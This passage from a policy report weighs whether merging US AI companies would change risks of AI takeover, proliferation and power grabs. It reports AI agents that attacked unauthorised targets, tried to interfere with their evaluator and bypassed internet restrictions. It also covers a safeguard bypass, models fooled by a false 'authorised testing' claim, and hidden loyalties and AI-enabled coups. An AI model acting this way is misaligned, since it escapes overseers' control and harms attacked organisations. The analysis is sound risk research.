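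Under the same assumption, a losing state has a reason to attack the leader's data centres. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back provided the other does too. Supporters of racing might argue that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is unavoidable because each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth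 so much. If it were worth only 3, the chance would have to be above one half.

The paper also includes a case that favours racing. If the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, a government concerned only with national survival will go ahead. The decision then depends on whether the United States can verify what China is doing.

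None of this is an argument against merging itself. A merged project could join a verified pause, and a Forethought author agreed that a single project might be much easier to stop than many. A government that created a single project in order to pause development would lower *t* in a way that a new Manhattan Project would not.

### When companies slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models would predict this change, and it is the clearest evidence from the year that competition weakens promises to pause. A domestic monopoly would have no American competitors, but it could still refuse to pause unless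 it had a significant lead over China.

Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

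This incident does not show that competition caused the failure, since a monopoly could have run the same evaluation with the same result. How the attack became public is more informative, because the victim was an independent company that was free to talk about it. A secret government project might have been able to keep such an incident quiet.

OpenAI then slowed some of its own development, which a simple race model would not predict. It announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses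 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A leading company can stop on its own while strong rivals continue. But OpenAI did so only after its agents had caused trouble, and its August pause lasted weeks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as hoping for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, and no company has paused for that long on its own.

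Many people inside the AI companies doubt that any company could slow down alone. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask for a slowdown itself, or for a merger.

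In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express, he accepts that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. A merger would remove that obstacle because coordination within a single project does not need permission.

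Altman agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk also endorsed the call. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Withholding them would do little about a takeover that began inside a company, where the most capable models run first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown might well protect Anthropic's lead, which is a reason to distrust Anthropic to set the pace but not a reason to reject a slowdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competition, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the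 aircraft's limitations. Boeing had only one main rival, so consolidating the AI industry into two projects might leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

Governments were less willing to slow down than the companies. Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. If Beijing sees even a slowdown as containment, it would probably not see an American national project as a safety measure.

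In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work while the president opposed slowing down. Under a national project, he would have decided whether to pause. These events cannot show how a monopoly would behave, because there wasn't one. Officials directly responsible for a dangerous system might become more cautious, and a later president might think differently, but anyone who expects a merger to lower *t* needs a reason for expecting it.

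### Losing control without a coup by machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden takeover or coordinated plot by AI systems. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the work, most people lose their pay and the influence that comes with being needed.

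Competition could push people to hand control of the economy to AI systems. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets faster AI systems make them. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying for further automation, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might stay comfortable for a while as they lose the ability to direct the economy. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Making each AI obey its owner would not prevent this, because it could be sensible for each owner to automate given what everyone else is doing.

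The scenario fits *t* only loosely, since it could happen without any AI having a goal that its developers did not intend. It would still count toward *t* if futures are classified by who ends up in lasting control and AI systems end up making the important decisions. Including it raises *t* under every structure, but a merger would do less to prevent it than to prevent a race between developers, because the relevant competition is mostly between the firms and states that *use* AI. Banks, for example, would still compete with each other even if they all bought their models from one project.

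A single supplier could slow the process by limiting access to its best systems. It would then decide which firms and institutions could automate, which is a lot of power for one organisation.

### What the published estimates measure

Estimates of takeover risk vary widely, partly because they refer to different events. A few of the figures in circulation are:

| Estimate | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
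| Below 10 per cent | Doom from misaligned AI | Forethought's own estimate |
| About 5 per cent | Human extinction, median forecast | Surveys summarised by Roussel and colleagues |
| 31 per cent | Bad or extremely bad outcomes | Earlier surveys summarised by Roussel and colleagues |
| 15 per cent | Catastrophe if states race to superintelligence | Assumption in Roussel and colleagues' model |

None of these is quite *t*. Extinction is too narrow, because people could survive under the permanent control of AI. "Bad outcomes" is too broad if it includes harm that people do with obedient systems. A 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers does not measure *t* either. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but an AI can seek power and fail to get it. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per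 cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Those percentages are the share of researchers who held that view, not the probability of a disaster.

Almost no published estimate depends on who builds AGI. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15 per cent risk to racing and none to a pause, but they base the 15 per cent on surveys about AI in general, so the difference between the two is an assumption of their model. Even a reliable estimate of 15 per cent for the world as it is would not show whether a merger would lower the risk to 5 per cent or raise it to 20. A survey of experts' views on that question would have to ask each of them for two probabilities, one for a likely version of a single national project and one for a likely version of several regulated companies.

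## Estimating the effect on the spread of dangerous capabilities

People who would misuse dangerous AI can get it in three ways. Someone can steal a developer's weights, the developer can publish them, or another developer can catch up and then publish its own weights or have them stolen. Merging the American companies would mainly affect theft and publication, and only within American jurisdiction. It might make the best American weights harder to steal and stop American developers from publishing theirs, but it would not stop a Chinese company from building a similar model and giving it away.

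The value of a merger therefore depends on how much of *x* comes from catch-up. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent through theft, 4 per cent through American open release and 8 per cent through catch-up, and that these are independent. Then *x* is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.92), or 14.3 per cent. If a merger cuts the risks from theft and open release to 1 per cent each, *x* falls to 9.8 per cent, a reduction of less than a third. Without the risk from catch-up, the same merger would cut *x* by about 70 per cent, from 6.9 per cent to 2.0 per cent.

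### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest reason to think proliferation could be the largest of the three risks. He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need uranium or plutonium, which few organisations can produce. If a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city, and some people with grudges would have done it.

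He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no global body can make every state cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so seriously harmed them too.

Those few matter because so many people could act. Suppose a million groups could use such a weapon, and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then about 9.5 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a decade. If only a thousand groups had access, the chance would be 0.01 per cent a year.

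Bostrom also considers holding back dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but he doubts either would be reliable enough alone. That leaves policing strong enough to stop almost any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to anything suspicious. He admits this could make tyranny easier, and he does not claim the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

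If it is true, however, a large increase in power-grab risk might be worth accepting. With *t* at 0.10, *x* at 0.60 and all three shares of lost value at 1, raising *q* from 0.10 to 0.20 adds only 0.03 to the expected loss, because a power grab could happen in so few futures. A policy that raised *q* by that much would offset the added loss if it cut *x* by about four points. But a merger of American companies is not the policy Bostrom describes. It would not restrict foreign developers or police any laboratories, so at best it would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

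### One target or several

Forethought expects a single project to have stronger infosecurity, all else equal, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, a larger security budget than any one company, and access to the government's best protection. With several projects, a thief needs to succeed against only one. For example, if each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. A single project could therefore be four times as likely as each company to lose its weights without increasing the overall risk of theft.

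This is why people say several projects are only as secure as the weakest. But the state can improve the weakest project's security without merging the projects. Forethought suggests it could provide security for every company, or set a very high standard and make the companies pay to meet it, which they might accept given how much they could earn from AGI. If that cut each company's risk to 4 per cent, the combined risk would be about 18 per cent. The damage from a theft also depends on what the least secure company has. If it is nine months behind the leader, the thief gets a model nine months out of date, and someone may be about to publish an equally good one.

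A merged project might also be larger than the companies it replaced, giving spies more people to bribe or deceive and more buildings to enter. In the discussion of Forethought's note, one of its authors imagined three labs of 100 people each being replaced by a national project of 1,000. A critic objected that a fair comparison would hold total resources fixed, in which case a merged project would have less to protect, for example one set of software libraries instead of three. Both could be right about different mergers, since a government trying to beat China would probably hire heavily, while one trying to slow down might not.

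The two also disagreed about timing. A merger might provoke attacks before the new project had its defences in place. The critic thought early thefts would do little harm because the stolen models would be weaker. The author was not confident that security would be strong by the time models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to reduce proliferation in general than to keep weights from China. Most thieves would fail against a harder target, but China is among the most capable, and a merger could make it try harder. This favours merging when estimating *x*, because a criminal group seems more likely than the Chinese government to release an engineered virus. Theft by China matters more for *t*, since it would shorten the American lead.

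Theft is a threat however AGI development is organized. Google's threat researchers reported in September that hackers increasingly target AI assets, including model weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

### Catching up without stealing the weights

The lag between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough measure of how long a restriction on the best models would last. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that this lag averaged about three months. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are a year old and measure general ability, so the lag in dangerous skills could be different.

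Open models were already good enough for some serious attacks by the summer of 2026. In August and September, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, an open-source hacking tool that lets an AI model choose and carry out each step of a break-in. They ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and broke into or took data from ten, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Thirteen operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and twelve on models from DeepSeek. The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. They told the models the work was authorised security testing, and the models did not refuse.

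Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs, without needing its weights. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests to American models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes networks of middlemen and pools of premium accounts that hid where the requests came from. The agencies claimed that by mid-2026 Zhipu (now also called Z.AI) had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way to improve its models' reasoning. China's embassy rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI industry.

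The claim suggests that selling access to a model helps others copy it, though it does not show that GLM learned to hack from American models. If a single project kept its best models off the market, rivals could not distil them, and this might slow catch-up more than better security for the weights would. But it would keep those models from hospitals, researchers and security teams. The agencies propose milder measures, such as checking customers' identities and giving suspected copiers worse answers, which competing companies could adopt without merging.

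### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 shows that a state may achieve little by restricting one model when others have similar abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After learning of this, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

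Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. But if it is right, the order denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere, while taking a model away from what Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls "hundreds of millions of people."

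Defenders got access back in stages. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

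A merger would not guarantee better decisions about access. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

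### How much AI helps attackers

For biological weapons, the best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

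The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The models tested are now more than a year old. Novices also may not be the greatest danger, since a small group with one trained biologist could already do much of the practical work and might need AI only for the hardest steps.

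The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and more worrying. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November in which attackers used, or plausibly used, AI. It classifies 79 of them (45 per cent) as attacks that AI partly carried out itself, compared with 13 of 80 (16 per cent) in 2025. Journalists and security firms are also paying more attention to AI, so part of the rise may come from better reporting.

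Some experts called the month "Black October". Several researchers had used AI to develop an attack on PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. A team led by an OpenAI initiative developed the fixes, released on 21 October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Many government websites went offline as a precaution, and attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws millions of times. Microsoft also issued its largest software update ever that month, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude.

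Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and cybersecurity companies about the month, and most reported 30 to 100 per cent more attacks than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. But according to LB.ua's summary of the survey, *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), the security firm Rapid7 saw 41 per cent more attacks but no more critical incidents, and the security firms Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases compared with the previous year.

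Unit 42, the research team that investigated the Cairn attacks, found a similar pattern. AI had increased the number of break-ins one person could attempt, but the attackers mostly used familiar flaws such as weak passwords and unpatched software, and ordinary precautions still worked. None of these attacks came close to the kind of catastrophe that *x* measures, and routine hacking can rise steeply without an equally steep rise in the risk of such a catastrophe.

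### Whether defence can keep up

Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues that attackers would win if many people controlled AGI. Herd considers only systems that could threaten humanity's survival, for example by inventing new weapons or quickly building better AI, which is a stricter standard than this report's definition of AGI (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, including kinds nobody had thought of, while an attacker would need only one that worked. Because the weapons would keep changing, a lasting balance like nuclear deterrence would be unlikely, and whoever struck first might win.

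Herd thinks preventing this would require watching every place where someone could build a superweapon or a more powerful AI. Those places would become smaller and more scattered as technology improved, so the surveillance would have to become total. Whoever ran it would then hold the concentrated power that sharing AGI was supposed to prevent. Herd would most like a pause, but without one he would therefore rather start with few people in control, partly because he is optimistic about rulers whose power is secure. He accepts that many parties might be able to run the surveillance together, using encryption to protect privacy, but nobody has shown how.

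In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, not to nuclear weapons, and thinks broad access makes the world safer because it gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He adds that if people use many different models, a blind spot in one does not endanger everybody, and the models can check each other. He thinks defence has the long-run advantage in software, but expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. He would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

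Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience over restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so stopping their spread would take intrusive, worldwide enforcement. They add that restricting AI to a few developers would create single points of failure. They would put defences where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud when the message arrives. Their case depends on AI spreading through society over decades, which would leave time to adapt, but an intelligence explosion could remove that time.

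These positions differ less than they seem to. Herd thinks today's open models probably make the world safer, and his objection applies to future systems. His argument also applies more to open access than to a merger, because five companies that keep their weights secret have not distributed AGI to the public. Even Naam thinks competition between closed companies would achieve much of what he wants, and that open models would add to it.

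They disagree about whether defence can keep up when defenders have equal access to AI. Equal access may not be enough, because defenders must still fix a flaw after finding it. Suppose defenders need nine months to repair the flaws that a new model reveals. If attackers get the model on the same day, they have nine months to use those flaws, but a four-month head start for defenders cuts that to five. Such a head start, like the one Anthropic gave its Mythos partners, lasts only until an open model catches up or someone bypasses a closed model's safeguards.

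Repairs carry risks too. In November, the US National Security Agency's network failed, and Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patches meant to fix the PHP flaws were to blame, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers the strain on emergency responders a sign of "the system working". That is fair for October, when a fix for PHP was available almost as soon as the flaws became public. Such strain would be less reassuring if attackers found the next such flaw first.

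Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, even with AI's help. Defence may depend on measures that work before anyone knows which virus is coming, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. If these measures are strong enough, a merger would not have to reduce *x* by much, because *x* would already be low. If AI can help a small group get round them, restricting the most capable models becomes much more valuable, but an American merger could restrict them only until developers elsewhere caught up.

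## Estimating the effect on the risk of a human power grab

If only a few people control the best models, the models are harder to steal, but those people also have what a would-be dictator needs. A merger that lowers *x* could therefore raise *q*, the risk of a power grab. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so an estimate has to start from how people have seized countries without it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

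A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to clear the streets, officials to keep the government running, and most other people to keep working, because a general strike can stop the economy. Any of these people can refuse. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that the work is at least tolerable, which a leader with an AI workforce would not have to do.

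A very small group can carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. 80,000 Hours cites a theory that coups are coordination games, in which each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, and plotters win by preventing everyone else from organising. Mature democracies almost never have coups, presumably because most people there expect everyone else to refuse to go along with one.

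AI could replace many of the people who could stop a power grab by refusing to take part. Suppose a president orders twenty military units to surround the legislature, and each human commander has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If copies of a single AI model command all twenty units, they will probably all make the same choice. If the model also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that no copy refuses could therefore be as high as 80 per cent. But if the developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, the copies' tendency to choose alike would protect the legislature.

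The old limits still mostly hold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models were tested in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A government could not yet replace its civil service with them. How quickly that changes will affect *q* under every structure, and a merger has little direct influence on how fast armies and ministries automate.

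### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could replace human accomplices in a coup. The simplest is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A government might train its military systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, perhaps because a war made speed seem more important than legal review. This requires no deception, and whoever held the office could then order the systems to carry out a coup.

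A merger would make this easier by bringing AI development closer to the executive branch. Forethought observes that there is only one president, whose staff can more easily work closely with one project than with five. The project would gain government resources that no company has, and each side would become less able to resist the other. Anthropic's refusal to allow certain Pentagon uses may achieve little, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier, but it was at least public. The director of a government project could be fired for refusing such a request.

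A hidden loyalty, by contrast, depends on deception. A company executive, a foreign spy or an official might secretly build one into an AI system, which could pass it on to the successors it helps to train, until armies and ministries relied on systems that served somebody else. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours says these are still very basic and easy to detect. It is less confident that auditors could detect future ones, because they might not get enough access, or might not have AI good enough to find what a much better system was hiding.

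Experts at rival companies could test a product for hidden loyalties, even without seeing its weights. After a merger, most of those experts would either work for the project they were supposed to check or have left the field. The government could hire outside auditors, but it would have to decide how much access to give them.

Exclusive access is even more dangerous, because a group with far better AI than anyone else would not need to place its systems in the army beforehand. It could hack into other people's military systems and disable or seize them. With a large enough advantage, it might use superhuman strategy and persuasion, or secretly build a military force. 80,000 Hours admits that this sounds like science fiction, and it would probably require a large intelligence explosion.

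Competition limits exclusive access because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to one that sells. A single project would not have that incentive, so Forethought expects the rest of society to have worse AI. That includes the legislators, judges and journalists who would have to resist a coup. They are not far behind now. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a merged American project released very little, Americans might have to rely on Chinese open models to check what their own government was doing.

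### Rules that a monopoly could ignore

A government could design a monopoly to share its power. For example, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the monopoly's models and sell access to them, and forbidding the monopoly to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But it warns that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to undo. A monopoly that stopped selling its best model would break a rule, but it would not lose revenue to rivals, as a competing company would. The officials enforcing that rule may also need the monopoly's models to do their jobs.

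Supporters of a merger can reply that competition depends on policy too, since a president who wanted a monopoly could merge the companies just before a coup. They can also point out that most presidents obey the constitution, even though it is only a set of rules.

Neither reply is quite convincing. Merging five companies takes time and many people's cooperation, which would give opponents some warning, whereas a project that already had a monopoly could quietly stop sharing its models. Presidents obey constitutions partly because the people below them would refuse to help break them. AI would weaken that check while the merger removed the competitors.

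The people in charge might also change or be replaced. Most of us behave decently partly because we depend on the goodwill of others, and someone who no longer needs customers, colleagues or voters loses that restraint. A post with so much power would attract people who want power. The good character of a project's first director is therefore weak evidence of how the tenth would behave, or how the first would behave after ten years. Heads of private companies can become isolated too, but they still have to keep their customers and staff as long as they have strong rivals.

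Since *q* covers power grabs anywhere in the world, the effect on other countries counts too. Even a perfectly accountable American merger could raise *q* if it prompted China to merge its own projects into a less accountable one.

### The risk with several projects

Even if the companies stayed separate, *q* would be above zero, because a president could still demand obedient military systems from a contractor, and insiders at any company could try to plant a hidden loyalty. More companies would also mean more insiders. As an illustration, if each of five companies independently carried a 1 per cent risk of a successful power grab by its own people, the combined risk would be 4.9 per cent. A merger would raise this part of *q* only if the merged project's risk were higher than that combined figure, rather than just higher than the 1 per cent for a single company. It probably would be, because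 plotters at the merged project would have no rival companies to get past.

A more serious problem is that one of the rivals might get far ahead of the others. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Police, auditors and armies will need AI that matches the systems criminals and hostile states use. As long as several companies have similar models, any of them can supply it. But an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a vast difference in capability, and then only the leader's own models would be good enough to defend against its AI.

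The government would depend on a single company even if it had never ordered a merger. If the company had trained its models to obey its chief executive, the army and police would be using systems that obeyed him. Or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A rough calculation shows how a small lead could become so important. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lead is 3.5 points. If automating AI research made progress ten times faster, a company that did it three months before its rivals would gain 35 points before they began to speed up. That is about the distance between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The tenfold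 speed-up is an assumption. If progress slowed again within those three months, perhaps because experiments needed more computing power than the company had, the lead would be smaller and rivals could catch up.

A lead in capability could also become a lead in wealth, but much more slowly. 80,000 Hours describes a country or company that keeps a monopoly on AI and grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. If it started with half of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would take about 20 years to reach 99 per cent. No country today has more than about a quarter of world output. The leader would also have to give up much of its trade and stop its technology from spreading. Other countries would therefore have far more time to respond than they would in a coup.

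Governments could try to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. Keeping the companies level would therefore keep *q* low but raise *t*. She is more interested in rules about which models companies must sell and whom those models obey.

### Nine changes of leader

So far, no company has gained a lasting lead over its rivals. The top model on Epoch's index changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That count includes every time a company overtook its own model, so it overstates the competition between companies. Epoch AI's table shows nine changes of leading company up to June 2026. OpenAI led for about four fifths of that time, including two stretches of more than six months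 each.

But the leads were often tiny. Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, well within the index's margin of error. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were at the top. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

This is good evidence that today's structure doesn't give any company a decisive strategic advantage, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. For most of this period, people did the bulk of the research, so a company three months behind needed about three months to reach the same point, and the leader had not become vastly more capable in the meantime. If the leader's models take over the research, rivals may still need three months to reach the point where the leader was, but by then the leader could be vastly more capable.

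The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company whose models were rapidly improving each other might keep the best ones internal, partly for safety and partly to protect its lead, and the public ranking would not reflect them. A power grab requires only one lasting lead, which could still emerge after seventeen changes at the top.

### A company, a country or a coalition

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes further, arguing that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone deciding that the world should have one. If developers can align AGI, the project must decide whom the systems should obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then produces superintelligence, the board may be able to raise an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone from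 building a competing system. The board could give the power back, for example by publishing the weights, but only if it chose to.

The note presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not the most likely outcome. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether one project can manage it without outside help. Nobody knows any of these yet.

The risk also depends on who develops AGI first. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far greater force, can monitor it, and can seize control of it once the danger becomes obvious. No higher authority can restrain a national project in the same way. Other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless it shared the model weights with them, but they would need to act in time.

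A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop from outside, especially if it included the whole semiconductor supply chain. It would be safer from the inside, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. So a coalition may be the structure least likely to put one person in charge, but also the most likely to dominate the countries it leaves out. Only a takeover by a small group clearly counts toward *q*, though the excluded countries might see little difference between that and domination by a coalition.

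Which countries join the project also affects the risk. In a survey of 24 countries that the note cites, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, only 31 per cent agreed. On this measure, a UN-led project would have a higher *q* than a coalition of democracies, although survey answers may not predict how governments would vote on an AGI board.

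The note favours governments over companies if a world government is a real prospect. Corporate boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. A company is still less likely than a state to become all-powerful, but if one did, fewer tested rules would restrain it.

### Is one project coming anyway?

If AGI development were inevitably going to end up under one project, voting against a merger would only delay the danger. Forethought denies that this outcome is inevitable. It claims that a second project can enter once revenue is double the training cost, but this assumes that competition would leave total revenue unchanged. Suppose a monopoly would earn three times its training costs, but competition between two projects lowered prices and halved total revenue. Each project would then earn only three quarters of its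 training costs, and one would probably leave.

Forethought accepts that a single project might be more efficient even when two could survive, because society would pay for training only once. But it argues that markets often fail to reach the most efficient result, and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra training cost. Antitrust law would do little to prevent a monopoly if Congress wanted one.

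Forethought treats a runaway lead as the most worrying route to a monopoly. One of its remedies would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The rule is clever because it limits the lead in capability instead of time. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could be up to a year behind, but if an intelligence explosion made it grow tenfold in a month, the permitted lead would shrink to a month. But more organisations would hold weights close to the frontier, which would give thieves more targets and could raise *x*.

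Forethought thinks measures like this, if implemented well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leading project would still be hugely powerful. Implementing them well would be hard for a government that might have only months to act.

Forethought's earlier note points out that contracts and partnerships could meet a government's security needs without a merger. However, *AGI and World Government* predicts that if a private company builds AGI first, the government will step in and hurriedly create its own project, without partners. A reader of Cotra's essay likewise thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried about the executive branch deciding what models should value and when to release them. A rushed merger could have a higher *q* than one that Congress had debated for a year. This is the best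 argument for planning a centralised project, even if one hopes never to need it.

### Published probabilities, and the missing ones

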